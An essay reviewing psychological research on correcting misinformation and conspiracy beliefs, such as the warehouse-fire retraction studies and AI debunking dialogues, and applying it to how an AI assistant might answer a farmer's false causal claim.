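# Should AI Assistants Explain Causal Mechanisms or Just Correct False Claims?

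## Three ways to answer a false claim

People often bring AI assistants an explanation of why something happened, such as why a harvest failed or who was behind a disaster. When the explanation is false, the assistant has to choose how to correct it. Psychologists have studied corrections since the late 1980s, mostly by having people read a news report and then a retraction of part of it. More recently, researchers have also tested corrections that an AI system writes in conversation. Findings from the two kinds of research differ somewhat on what a correction needs to contain.

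Suppose a farmer tells an assistant that the seasonal rains came late because someone is tampering with the clouds. The assistant could reply, "No, nobody is tampering with the clouds." This is a flat rebuttal, a reply that rejects a claim and gives little or no reason. The farmer has little basis for believing it except trust in the assistant.

The assistant could instead reply, "The rains came just as late in several years before anyone knew how to seed a cloud." This is counterevidence, meaning specific facts or arguments against a claim or the reasons given for it. If rainfall records confirm this, the fact counts against the claim no matter who states it, and the farmer can look it up, but the farmer still does not know why the rains were late.

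A third possible reply is, "The rains arrive with a belt of moist air that moves with the seasons, and this year unusual sea temperatures held it back." This is a mechanistic explanation, which describes the parts and steps by which a system produces an outcome. It answers the farmer's original question, and knowing that the rains depend on the sea gives the farmer some idea what to watch next year. But it doesn't rule out tampering, because a late season can have two causes. It weakens the claim only by making tampering unnecessary to explain the late rains, whereas counterevidence bears on the claim directly.

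An assistant can combine these replies or use intermediate forms. For instance, a causal alternative names a different cause ("it was the sea temperatures") without necessarily explaining how that cause works. Researchers often use broader categories. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, a review by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), contrasts a retraction, which only negates the claim, with a refutation, which explains why it is false, and concludes that detailed refutations work better. But a refutation may include counterevidence, another cause or both, so that finding on its own does not show which of them helps.

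The farmer's claim is also a conspiracy theory, at least if "someone" means powerful people acting in secret. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) uses the term for theories that attribute events to secret, malevolent plots by powerful conspirators. Some such theories are true. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tobacco industry put forward fake experts in the 1960s to create the appearance of a scientific debate about the harms of smoking. Anyone who suspected this at the time held a conspiracy theory. In Dolan's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (2026), the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz advises institutions not to dismiss a discussion because it sounds like conspiracy theorizing, and to document what the evidence does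 and does not support. Likewise, the label gives an assistant no reason to reject the farmer's claim.

### Why a denial may leave a gap

The usual argument for explaining relies on the idea of a mental model, a person's internal picture of what causes what, which they use to explain and predict. In the farmer's model, someone interferes with the clouds, so the rain comes late and planting is delayed. The model explains this year's late rain and predicts more of it next year unless someone stops the interference. A flat rebuttal removes the interference, leaving the farmer's model with no cause for the late rain.

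Ecker and colleagues describe this as a gap, and think it matters most when an event, such as a fire, must have had a cause. *The Debunking Handbook Part 5*, a guide from the climate-science website Skeptical Science, says that as a result people prefer an incorrect model to an incomplete one. Connor Desai and Reimers describe a slightly different view in *But where's the evidence?*, that people will tolerate an inconsistent picture, in which they keep using a detail they know has been withdrawn, sooner than an incoherent one in which the event has no cause. Psychologists call this tendency to go on reasoning from information one knows has been retracted the continued influence effect. They have shown it many times with fictional news stories, most famously one about a warehouse fire.

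Independent evidence also suggests that people care about causes in this way. Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations* reviews research in which people asked to find out why an event happened overwhelmingly requested information about possible mechanisms rather than factors that merely tend to accompany such events. In another line of work, participants learned that cars of a certain size and colour got better mileage, and they attributed this to size. They took colour more seriously as a cause once somebody suggested how it might matter, for example by affecting the driver's mood. Suggesting a mechanism, even a rather flimsy one, can make a cause more believable.

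If people keep using a false claim because it supplies a cause, then a reply that supplies a different cause should reduce their reliance on the claim more than a reply that only removes the false one. The difference should be larger when people have to reason ("what should the village do before next season?") than when they merely rate the claim, because people use their causal model to reason. It should be smaller or absent for false claims that explain nothing, such as a wrong date. Lewandowsky and colleagues advise that the new cause should explain as much as the false one did and be no more complex, which is hard to achieve when the new cause is the weather.

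The gap account applies only to some kinds of explanation. Connor Desai and Reimers gave some readers a bare correction and others a correction that included why the original source was wrong, either an error or a lie. Both reduced reliance on the false detail by about the same amount. This would be expected if readers need the missing cause, since learning that a witness lied does not tell them what started the fire.

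Two complications weaken the argument. First, detailed replies may work better because of how memory works, not because they fill a causal gap. Ecker and colleagues explain that false information stays in memory and competes with its correction, and that extra detail gives the correction more chances to come to mind. Second, people want a complete picture more in some situations than in others. The British Psychological Society describes work by Hamby and colleagues in which readers relied less on a retracted detail when the story ended badly for the patient. The researchers suggest that people try harder to be accurate about the causes of bad outcomes. A failed planting season is a bad outcome, so the farmer may be more open to an accurate picture than the gap account predicts.

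### Rival predictions

Counterevidence may be enough. Costello and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories failed because they lacked depth and were not tailored to the believer. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong or misread, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence, so a stock answer can fail to address either one's reasons. On this view, beliefs rest on reasons, and confidence should fall once a reply has dealt with them. A lesson on the monsoon would add little if the farmer's real reason was a strange aircraft overhead on the day the rains were due. The preprint *Just the facts*, which varied how an AI argued with believers, supports this view. The AI's effect on belief disappeared only when the researchers told it to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

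A more pessimistic prediction is that none of the three replies will do much. Many psychologists hold that conspiracy theories serve needs, such as control, certainty, security or a sense of being unusual, and that people protect these beliefs by selectively ignoring evidence. Ecker and colleagues add that a correction can feel like an attack on a person's identity, and that some people reject vaccines even though they know the scientific consensus. The preprint *To be continued* describes a related challenge to the gap account from newer theories, which hold that retracted claims can keep their influence even when people remember the retraction, because motivation and reasoning interfere.

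The strong form of the pessimistic view looks wrong. Ecker and colleagues see a developing consensus that even corrections contradicting a person's worldview usually help somewhat, and Costello and colleagues reported that a short AI dialogue lowered belief by about a fifth. *Science* has issued an expression of concern about inconsistencies in the Costello data, although the researchers say a reanalysis upholds the findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. This evidence easily fits a weaker form of the view, in which needs and loyalties may slow belief change without preventing it. For example, a farmer who distrusts everyone in the capital may well discount a correct account of sea temperatures.

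The remaining worry is that an explanation is longer than a denial, so it may confuse the reader or repeat the falsehood often enough to make it familiar, and people tend to judge familiar statements true. Researchers once feared that corrections would regularly backfire by strengthening the belief they attacked. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that determined attempts to produce a backfire through familiarity alone have failed. They found only one study that directly tested whether too many counterarguments backfire, and in it a larger number of relevant counterarguments generally reduced misconceptions further. These findings ease the worry about repetition and the number of arguments. But a false claim such as "someone is tampering with the clouds" is very easy to follow, and the findings do not settle whether a person can follow a chain of physical causes.

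### Measuring a change of mind

Deciding between these predictions requires measurements, which researchers report in two main units. Belief points measure how much a person's rating of a claim changes on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score is from the average. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

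In an invented experiment, people who read the claim about the clouds rate their belief in it at 50 on average, and those who also read a correction rate it at 38. The correction lowers belief by 12 points. If the standard deviation is 30, the effect size is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4. If people's opinions are closer together, with a standard deviation of 15, the same 12 points give an effect size of 0.8. A headline writer might call the result a 24% drop, since 12 is 24% of 50.

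The choice of comparison group matters as much as the unit. If another group never reads the claim and rates it at 32, corrected readers are 6 points above that group, an effect size of 0.2 at the wider spread. Those 6 points are the influence that the correction failed to remove. A 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined both kinds of comparison for misinformation about science, and entered the leftover influence as a negative number. Doing the same here with a simple average gives (0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.1, which looks like failure, though the correction removed 12 of the 18 points that the claim had added.

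The published pooled effect was 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that the pooling had produced the null result. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the pooling, partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both comparisons, but gave the effect of correction by itself as 0.39. Whether corrections "work" therefore depends on what they are compared with.

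Conspiracy beliefs have proved harder to shift. Stasielowicz's meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, covers 56 samples and nearly 28,000 people. The average effect was g = 0.16, or just under 5 belief points if the standard deviation is 30. Interventions that check specific claims and tailor their content to the belief may have effects above 0.3. Stasielowicz rates 82% of the studies as at high risk of bias, so these figures are rough.

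### What works and what an assistant ought to do

Belief points measure how much a belief changes, not whether it becomes more accurate. A technique that lowers belief in cloud tampering by 12 points might also lower belief that the tobacco industry used fake experts by 12 points, which would be a loss because the tobacco claim is true. Even when a claim is false, two replies that lower belief equally can leave people with different levels of understanding. A farmer who learns something about how the rains arrive, rather than only that the claim is false, can test the next rumour against that knowledge and find fault with the assistant's account if it is wrong.

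Experiments can show which reply reduces false belief most, but they do not settle which reply an assistant ought to give. That also depends on whether the person ends up better informed and free to judge, and on the circumstances. Someone about to drink bleach as a cure needs to hear "don't, it will hurt you" well before any chemistry, even if the chemistry would teach more. The farmer has until next season, so there is time to explain. The colour-of-the-car experiment gives another reason to keep the two questions separate, because it suggests that people respond favourably to a mechanism whether or not it is the right one. An assistant that cared only about ratings would have to prefer a neat false story about the sea to an accurate but untidy one whenever the false story moved the farmer further.

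## Finding out what the person believes and what is missing

People can believe the same theory for different reasons, so an assistant has to ask why they believe it before choosing a reply. For example, a farmer who has read that governments seed clouds, as several do, would find an explanation of sea temperatures evasive.

The assistant needs to know exactly what the person claims, why they believe it and how sure they are, ideally as a number from 0 to 100. The exact claim matters because "someone is tampering with the clouds" could mean a local seeding programme or a foreign weapon, and evidence against the weapon does not rule out the programme. The number helps the assistant tell someone who half-heard a rumour from someone who has held the theory for years. The reasons matter most because the reply has to address them. Costello and colleagues had believers write out their reasons before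 the AI replied, and this kind of tailoring seems to make interventions more effective.

The assistant should not delay its answer to ask questions. Someone who types "did they really seed the clouds?" wants a reply, and the assistant can give a short one and then ask what prompted the question.

### Matching the reply to the reason

Once the assistant knows the person's reasons, it can work out what they are missing. Some reasons rest on a misunderstanding of how a system behaves, and these call for an explanation of the mechanism. People who think explosives brought down the World Trade Center often point out that burning jet fuel is not hot enough to melt steel. They are right, so contradicting them doesn't help. They are missing the fact that steel loses much of its strength hundreds of degrees below its melting point, and a weakened beam sags under a load it used to carry. People who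 suspect aircraft of spraying chemicals sometimes argue that ordinary vapour would vanish within seconds, but the trails are mostly ice, which lingers when the surrounding air is moist.

Other claims dispute a record, and these call for evidence. Marsh and Kleinberg, in *Go Big or Go Hoax* (2025), collected 40 conspiracy theories from websites and paired each with a factual account. One theory is that the US government used actors to stage a church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas. The relevant evidence is that cameras in the church recorded the whole attack and that the Texas Rangers led an investigation into it. A general explanation of how shootings happen would not address the theory.

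The topic does not settle which reply is right. If a person disputes a vote count because they think officials altered the totals, the assistant should point to the recount and the signed tally sheets. But someone who doubts the count because a candidate's lead vanished overnight may only need to learn the mechanism, which is that some places count postal ballots last and postal voters can lean a different way. The theory that the World Health Organization engineered HIV needs both kinds of reply. In Marsh and Kleinberg's factual account, the virus passed from chimpanzees and gorillas to people in the early 20th century. Explaining how a virus makes that jump gives the mechanism, and the date is counterevidence because the organisation did not exist until 1948.

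Some reasons are about trust. If the farmer says "they have always lied to us", neither a mechanism nor an official record will do much by itself to persuade the farmer, so the assistant should look for evidence the farmer can check without trusting those people, such as the rain gauge at a local school.

The rule is an inference from the research on causal gaps. A proper test would give some people a reply that matches their reason and others one that does not.

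### Plots that may be real

Some suspicions turn out to be true, as the one about the tobacco industry did, and others are partly true. Marsh and Kleinberg used a partly true one about Project Moon Dust, a real US Air Force project during the Cold War. In the factual account it recovered crashed Soviet satellites and rocket debris, and in the conspiracy theory it recovered crashed alien spacecraft. An assistant that replied "there was no such project" would be wrong. The person could quickly find this out, and would then have good reason to doubt the rest of the reply.

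A better reply separates what the evidence establishes from what people allege. For Moon Dust, that means confirming that the project existed, describing the Soviet hardware and saying that the alien part lacks support. For an unresolved allegation, such as a ministry hiding the failure of an irrigation scheme, the assistant may have to say that nobody outside the ministry knows yet. It can still say what would settle the matter, perhaps an audit or an authenticated document. It should not treat an earlier plot by the same people as proof of a new one, though the earlier plot does make a new one more plausible. It should also treat a lack of proof as only weak evidence of innocence when the suspects control the records.

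*Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition* (2024) points out that when people agree with a conspiracy statement in a survey, researchers cannot tell whether those people are drawn to the conspiratorial content or simply find the statement plausible. An assistant has the same reason not to treat one suspicion as a sign that the person is generally gullible.

### Do believers want a simple story?

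It would also help to know what kind of explanation believers find convincing. One common idea is that conspiracy theories appeal to people because they are simple, with one hidden group explaining a confusing set of events. In *Explanation Hubris and Conspiracy Theories* (2018), Marsh and Vitriol described these theories as tending to lack causal complexity. In *The Compelling Complexity of Conspiracy Theories* (2022), Marsh, Coachys and Kleinberg tested whether ordinary readers see them that way.

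In their first experiment, 192 people each read ten explanations, half of them conspiracy theories and half factual accounts, and never saw both versions of the same event. For the death of Princess Diana, the conspiracy version said the British state murdered her over her relationship with Dodi Fayed, and the factual version said an intoxicated driver lost control of the car while photographers were chasing it. On a complexity scale from 0 to 100, readers rated the conspiracy theories 45.7 on average and the factual accounts 41.1.

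Real conspiracy theories might contain more parts than factual accounts, so the second experiment used invented ones. In one, the Soviet government paid Hollywood producers to air the cartoon *The Jetsons* as propaganda. The factual counterpart had the same number of parts in the same causal arrangement. The 200 readers still rated the conspiracy theories as more complex, by 40.5 to 33.3. In both experiments, people who found the conspiracy theories more complex also tended to find them more believable, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.35 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship). For the factual accounts, the correlation was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

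These results are weak evidence against the idea that people choose conspiracy theories because they seem simple. The differences in complexity are only about 5 and 7 points. Most readers were also sceptics, rating the theories' believability at 36 and 15 out of 100, so we can learn little from the averages about how committed believers see the theories. Some readers took "complex" to mean having many parts, while others took it to mean hard to understand. The correlations could arise because complexity attracts people or because believers have thought about the theories more and see more in them. Marsh and colleagues suggest another possibility, that secrecy itself leads people to suspect a larger web of causes behind the ones the theory names.

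Believers may value how much a theory explains. In a study of 400 people, Marsh and Kleinberg again found that conspiracy theories were rated as more complex, and they also asked how much each explanation accounted for. Readers gave conspiracy theories 32 out of 100 and factual accounts 45. But these ratings were more closely tied to belief for conspiracy theories, with a correlation of 0.79, than for factual accounts, with 0.51. An assistant should therefore find out what the theory explains for this particular person. If it explains the aircraft as well as the late rain, a reply that covers only the rain will seem incomplete. The study doesn't support adding detail for its own sake, since factual accounts gained nothing from seeming complex.

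Some people may care especially that an explanation is coherent. *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* (2026) examines whether systemizing, the drive to find consistent rules behind events, contributes to conspiracy belief. The first of its two studies sorted 412 adults into four groups of people with similar scores. The strongest systemizers, 14% of the sample, believed more conspiracy theories than the two groups that systemized least, although their reasoning about scientific evidence was roughly as good as that of one of those groups. However, the group with the highest average conspiracy belief had the weakest scientific reasoning and only moderate systemizing.

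The second study surveyed 145 autistic adults, because autistic people tend to score high on systemizing. Systemizing strengthened the link between autistic traits and conspiracy belief, but its own correlation with conspiracy belief was only 0.10. The paper marks this as statistically significant, yet with 145 people a correlation needs to reach about 0.16 to pass the usual test. An autism diagnosis is not a useful clue to conspiracy belief either. Roels, Begeer and colleagues (2024), in *Conspiracy mentality in autistic and non-autistic individuals*, found very similar levels of conspiracy thinking in autistic adults and a community sample, though among the autistic adults an interest in numbers and patterns did predict it.

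This evidence is all correlational, and it gives an assistant no grounds for profiling anyone. The person's own reasons are a better guide. For example, a farmer who has recorded rainfall dates for twenty years will want a reply that accounts for those dates.

### Asking people to explain their own belief

Asking might also change the person's mind, by showing them that they know less than they thought. Psychologists call overestimating one's understanding in this way the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, tried a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after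 they tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One reason may be that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests, so the wording of the question matters. If the assistant asks how the tampering works, the farmer can answer "they keep the rain away", which only restates the claim. It is harder to restate the claim in answer to "What does the aircraft release, and what happens to the cloud next?" Marsh and Vitriol instructed people to state "precisely how each step causes the next step".

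Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether explaining how policies work would moderate people's political views. They asked 198 Americans about policies such as a flat tax and had each person explain how two policies work. Self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among the 87 people who gave their views both before and after, the average distance from neutral fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a possible 3. In a second experiment, people who explained the mechanism became more moderate, while people who listed reasons for their position did not. Fernbach and colleagues argue that reasons can draw on values or hearsay, whereas explaining a mechanism forces people to confront what they don't know.

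The finding that explaining a policy moderates people's views has not replicated. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 people, compared with 112 in the original second experiment. Participants again felt they understood less after explaining, but their positions were no less extreme. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people who articulated their understanding took more extreme positions, the opposite of the original result. FORRT's online replication atlas, in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists both attempts as failures. Explaining seems to make people humbler about what they know, but it doesn't reliably change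 which policies they support.

Vitriol and Marsh found in 2018 that people who still felt they understood political issues after trying to explain them endorsed more conspiracy theories. Confidence in understanding devices was not linked to endorsing them. Marsh and Vitriol then followed 210 voters through the 2016 US presidential election. After the vote, the participants explained step by step how the election was decided, and their self-rated understanding fell from 0.69 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clinton voters who remained confident grew more convinced that the election was illegitimate, but Trump voters showed no such pattern. Because everyone wrote an explanation, the study cannot show whether explaining reduced suspicion.

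### Is asking enough?

*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. Street epistemology means talking to people about how they came to hold a belief, without arguing against it. The researchers surveyed 2,036 US adults and selected for each believer a conspiracy theory that person had rated at least 6 out of 10. One group of believers then listed their reasons for the belief, another listed their reservations, and a third talked to a chatbot that asked about both and offered no facts of its own. Everyone then rated the belief again.

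Average belief fell in all three groups, with no statistically significant difference between them, so the chatbot did not do measurably better than a text box. A further group listed reservations about ordinary statements on food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief fell about as much. Belief did not change significantly among the most conspiracy-minded third of participants, or among people who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate, although Meyer and colleagues suspect that this question measured how sure people were of being right.

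Even the average fall is hard to interpret, because no group simply rated the belief twice. The researchers chose beliefs that people had rated highly, and high ratings tend to drift back towards the middle when people are asked again, so some of the fall could have happened without any intervention.

So asking questions is not enough. It carries little risk of spreading false facts, and Meyer and colleagues value it for respecting people's autonomy. But reflection weakens beliefs about food as readily as it weakens belief in a conspiracy theory, so it does not help people tell true claims from false ones. A farmer who works through the steps of the supposed tampering may become less sure of it and still not know why the rains were late, just as after a flat rebuttal. The assistant's questions are useful mainly because the answers show it what to explain.

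## Offering another cause in place of the false one

The simplest way for an assistant to fill a causal gap is to name another cause. The evidence that this helps comes from a line of experiments that began in 1988, when Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used a story about a warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, adapted the story for students at the University of Michigan, and psychologists have used versions of it since.

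### The warehouse fire

The students read a series of short messages about the investigation of a fire at a stationery warehouse. A fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet, and a police investigator reports that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages describe thick, oily smoke, several explosions and two firefighters in hospital after breathing toxic fumes. Near the end, the investigator reports that the closet was actually empty before the fire. The warehouse itself held paper, envelopes, school supplies and photocopiers.

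The students then wrote down what they remembered, did something else for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire. Some questions asked for facts from the messages, and others required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. Without knowing which version each student had read, a scorer counted the answers that fitted the paint-and-gas account, including answers that blamed carelessness or mentioned the closet without saying it was empty.

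In the first experiment, with 61 students, those who read the retraction gave 3.40 paint-and-gas answers on average, and those who never saw a retraction gave 3.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet 80% of the students who read the retraction remembered it.

One possible explanation is that paint and gas were simply on the students' minds. To test this, Johnson and Seifert had some students read that the closet was empty and that the alarm came from the manager of a shop across the street, which sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Later, 80% of these students could say what the shop sold, but they gave an average of only 1.13 paint-and-gas answers. Mentioning paint and gas hardly influenced students' reasoning unless those materials could have caused the fire.

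When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas, although nearly two-thirds had used them somewhere in their answers. An experimenter who asked only the direct question would have concluded that little was left to correct.

The second experiment, with 81 students, compared a retraction alone with a retraction plus another cause. Some students read an extra message saying that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags near the bales of paper, along with several emptied steel drums. The table gives the average number of answers of each kind per student.

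| What students read | Paint-and-gas answers | Arson answers | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction and the rags | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Empty closet from the start, and the rags | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The retraction alone again barely helped. When students also learned of the rags, paint-and-gas answers fell to 2.60, about three-quarters of the way down to the level of students who had never heard of paint or gas in the closet. But direct mentions of paint or gas hardly changed, perhaps because arson explains who started the fire better than it explains the fumes. A student who accepted arson could still mention the paint when asked about the fumes.

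The students who read about the rags relied on the false detail less than those who read the retraction alone, even though they were less likely to remember the retraction (75% versus 95%). This counts somewhat against the idea that fuller corrections work because they come to mind more easily. But each group had only about twenty students, so the difference in memory could be due to chance.

The story makes it hard for a bare retraction to work. Paper and envelopes do not explode, so a student who stops blaming the gas cylinders has no explanation for the explosions. The story also makes arson easy to believe, since the messages mention an earlier fire on the premises, fire code violations and an insured owner. An assistant correcting a real rumour may not have clues like these that already point to the true cause.

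### A name is enough only if people know the rest

The message about the rags does not contain the word "arson", or explain how petrol ignites or how a fire spreads through paper. The students could fill in all of that themselves because they already had a rough idea of how arson works. The experiment therefore supports naming a cause that people already understand.

If an assistant tells a farmer only that sea temperatures delayed the rain, the farmer may have no idea how warm water a thousand kilometres away could do that. To use this cause in thinking about next season, the farmer needs the mechanism as well. This problem rarely arises in studies of causal alternatives, because the causes they offer are familiar.

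*Displacing Misinformation about Events* (2015), by Nyhan and Reifler, found the same effect in a political story. Participants read about a fictional state senator who resigned amid rumours of a bribery investigation. Some then read a denial backed by a letter from prosecutors, while others read that the senator was leaving to become president of a university. The alternative explanation reduced the rumour's influence significantly more than the denial did, even though a letter from prosecutors is unusually strong evidence.

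That result favours a causal alternative over counterevidence, as the gap account predicts. But nobody needs an explanation of how a job offer leads to a resignation. The letter also dealt only with the investigation, so it left the resignation unexplained. Counterevidence might do better against a claim where people agree on the event and dispute only the culprit.

### Does the effect replicate?

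Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, translated the warehouse story into French and ran the basic comparison online with 44 people. Twenty-one read about the paint and gas and then the retraction, and 23 read from the start that the closet was empty. For each of six inference questions, people divided ten points among four possible answers according to how plausible each seemed, instead of writing their own. One of the four always fitted the paint and gas.

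People who had read the false detail gave the paint-and-gas answers 21.7 of a possible 60 points, and people who had never heard of the paint and gas gave them 15.8. Spreading the points evenly would give 15, so the second group treated those answers as about as likely as any other. The false detail added roughly one point per question. The effect size was 0.69, less than half the 1.52 in Johnson and Seifert's fuller 1994 report. The sample was small, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29.

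This supports the claim that false information keeps some influence after it is retracted. The French study did not test whether offering another cause helps, because none of its participants read about one. Laurent and colleagues suggest that adding one, such as a statement that the fire was a criminal act, would have made the correction stronger.

Laurent and colleagues also discuss a result from *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* that is harder to reconcile with the others. The comparison group never read that there was paint and gas in the closet, but did read that a closet "reportedly containing" them had been empty. These people mentioned paint and gas as often as people who had read both the claim and its retraction. The retraction may have removed all the influence of the claim, or the denial alone may have made the comparison group think of paint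 and gas. Laurent and colleagues note that everyone in that study had to spend at least ten seconds on each message, which may have made the correction more effective.

If denying a rumour can introduce people to it, an assistant should not bring up rumours the person has not mentioned. For example, a farmer who only asks why the rains are late does not need to hear that nobody tampered with the clouds.

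### How good the other cause has to be

Johnson and Seifert limited their conclusion to alternatives that fill the false cause's role well. They write that people seem to look for a cause that is both operative, meaning at work in the right place at the right time, and sufficient, meaning enough to bring about the outcome in the circumstances, and paint in a shop across the street is neither.

These conditions apply to the farmer's case. Saying that sea temperatures affect the rains does not show that they were unusual this year, so it gives the farmer no reason to think they played a part in this delay. If the sea was only slightly warmer than usual, the farmer can fairly ask whether that is enough to delay the rains by three weeks. An assistant that names the sea as the cause should have evidence that its temperature was unusual and that the difference was large enough, and should say so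 if it has evidence for only one.

The alternative cause may also need to be a typical one. Rich, Donovan and Rapp (2022) questioned whether offering another cause helps regardless of how typical that cause is. Arson is a common explanation for a fire, as a better job is for a resignation, but true causes can be rare. If an unusual fungus destroyed a crop and everyone suspects a jealous neighbour, people who have known many jealous neighbours but never come across the fungus will think the neighbour the more likely cause. An assistant would then need to name the fungus and give evidence for it, such as a laboratory result.

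Even a good alternative usually leaves some of the false belief in place. Johnson and Seifert found in 1994 that offering an alternative eliminated the influence of the misinformation, but *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* describes that result as more the exception than the rule. The paper cites two meta-analyses in support of offering an alternative, and in its own three studies, alternatives consistently reduced reliance on the false claim. The influence sometimes disappeared when the correction both offered an alternative and directly addressed the claim.

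Once a person has raised a false claim, an assistant should both reject it and give the true cause. If the assistant gives only the true cause, the person may not infer that the claim is false, because two causes can be true together, as with tampering and a warm sea. Research on teaching also supports explicit rejection. *The effectiveness of refutation text*, a meta-analysis of 294 effects from 76 studies, found a consistent advantage for texts that refute a misconception over texts that do not.

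Warnings also help. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) tested warning people beforehand that some of what they were about to read might mislead them. A detailed warning about the continued influence effect reduced it more than a general reminder that people do not always check facts before spreading them. Combining the detailed warning with a plausible alternative reduced the effect further but did not remove it.

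An assistant can rarely warn people about a rumour in advance, because they usually come to it with the rumour already in mind. But when someone asks about a disaster that is still unfolding, it could say which reports are provisional and why early reports of causes are often wrong.

### When there is no other cause to offer

Connor Desai and Reimers point out that sometimes nobody knows the true cause, so they tested whether explaining where a falsehood came from would work instead. As described in the section on the three replies, telling people that the source had lied or made a mistake worked no better than a bare correction.

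A larger version of the test, with 365 American adults, gave the same result. Between 23% and 28% of the people in each corrected group remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas in at least one answer, whether or not they had learned why the original report was wrong. Another version added a story about a van crash, with the false detail that the driver had been drinking. Explaining where the error came from again made no difference. But all the corrections worked much better for the van than for the warehouse. The researchers had not expected this and could only guess at the reason. So the size of the continued influence effect depends a good deal on the story, and a figure from the warehouse fire may not carry over to vaccines or rainfall.

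That second version also included a message listing the usual causes of industrial fires, to give people another explanation to offer, but this does not seem to have been enough. Among people who read the warehouse story and a correction, between half and four-fifths remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas in their answers. Each group had only about twenty people, so the exact figures mean little, but a list of general causes of fires is plausibly a poor substitute for the cause of this one.

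The origin of a claim can still be relevant. If the farmer believes in the tampering because of a video, the fact that the video shows a different country in a different year is counterevidence. It removes the farmer's reason for the belief, though it does not explain why the rains were late.

If the cause is unknown, the assistant should say so. It can still give the evidence against the false claim and describe what investigators are looking at. It should not fill the gap with a guess, even though a guess might reduce belief in the rumour. The experiments on the warehouse fire do not guard against false explanations, because the students could not check whether the rags were the real cause, and the results would have been the same if they were not.

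### Detailed and short corrections

An assistant can name a cause in a few words or explain it over several paragraphs. Some evidence suggests that people benefit from more detail. Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis of science misinformation covered 74 experiments and about 60,000 participants, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research Identifies Factors That Make Correcting Misinformation About Science More Successful*. It found that detailed corrections were more successful. Corrections also worked better among people who already knew something about the subject, and worse on politically polarised subjects.

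But "detailed", like "refutation", does not show which kind of content helps, and the history of the rumour, at least, seems to add little. The experiments compared also differ in many other ways, so one of those differences could explain why detailed corrections had better results.

How the content is arranged seems to matter less. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, ran four experiments and found that format made little difference to belief as long as the correction included the key ingredients. They suggest that fact-checkers should worry more about reaching the people who hold the false belief. An assistant mostly doesn't have this problem, because the person has come to it.

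### The dispute over the 2023 average

The same meta-analysis is better known for concluding that attempts to debunk science misinformation were, on average, not successful. Butler and colleagues, in an early version of their critique, quoted its average effect as 0.19, from 205 effects. Chan and Albarracín then found mistakes in how they had coded some effects, and the corrected average is the 0.11 quoted earlier, from 245 effects.

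The dispute is over averaging how much corrections reduced a false claim's influence with how much influence remained. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five the dieter still wanted to lose, and concluding that the diet had no effect.

Simmons averaged the two kinds of effect separately and got 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for the effect of misinformation that persists after correction. In a response to Simmons, Chan and Albarracin used a different statistical model and got 0.39 and −0.34. Simmons warns against citing either of his own averages because the experiments behind them are so unlike one another, but they are enough to show roughly what a pooled effect near zero means. If misinformation raises belief by the amount that a correction removes plus the amount that persists, then corrections remove 0.39 out of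 0.73, or a little over half, using Chan and Albarracin's averages, and 55% using Simmons's. These shares are rough because most of the experiments measured only one of the two effects.

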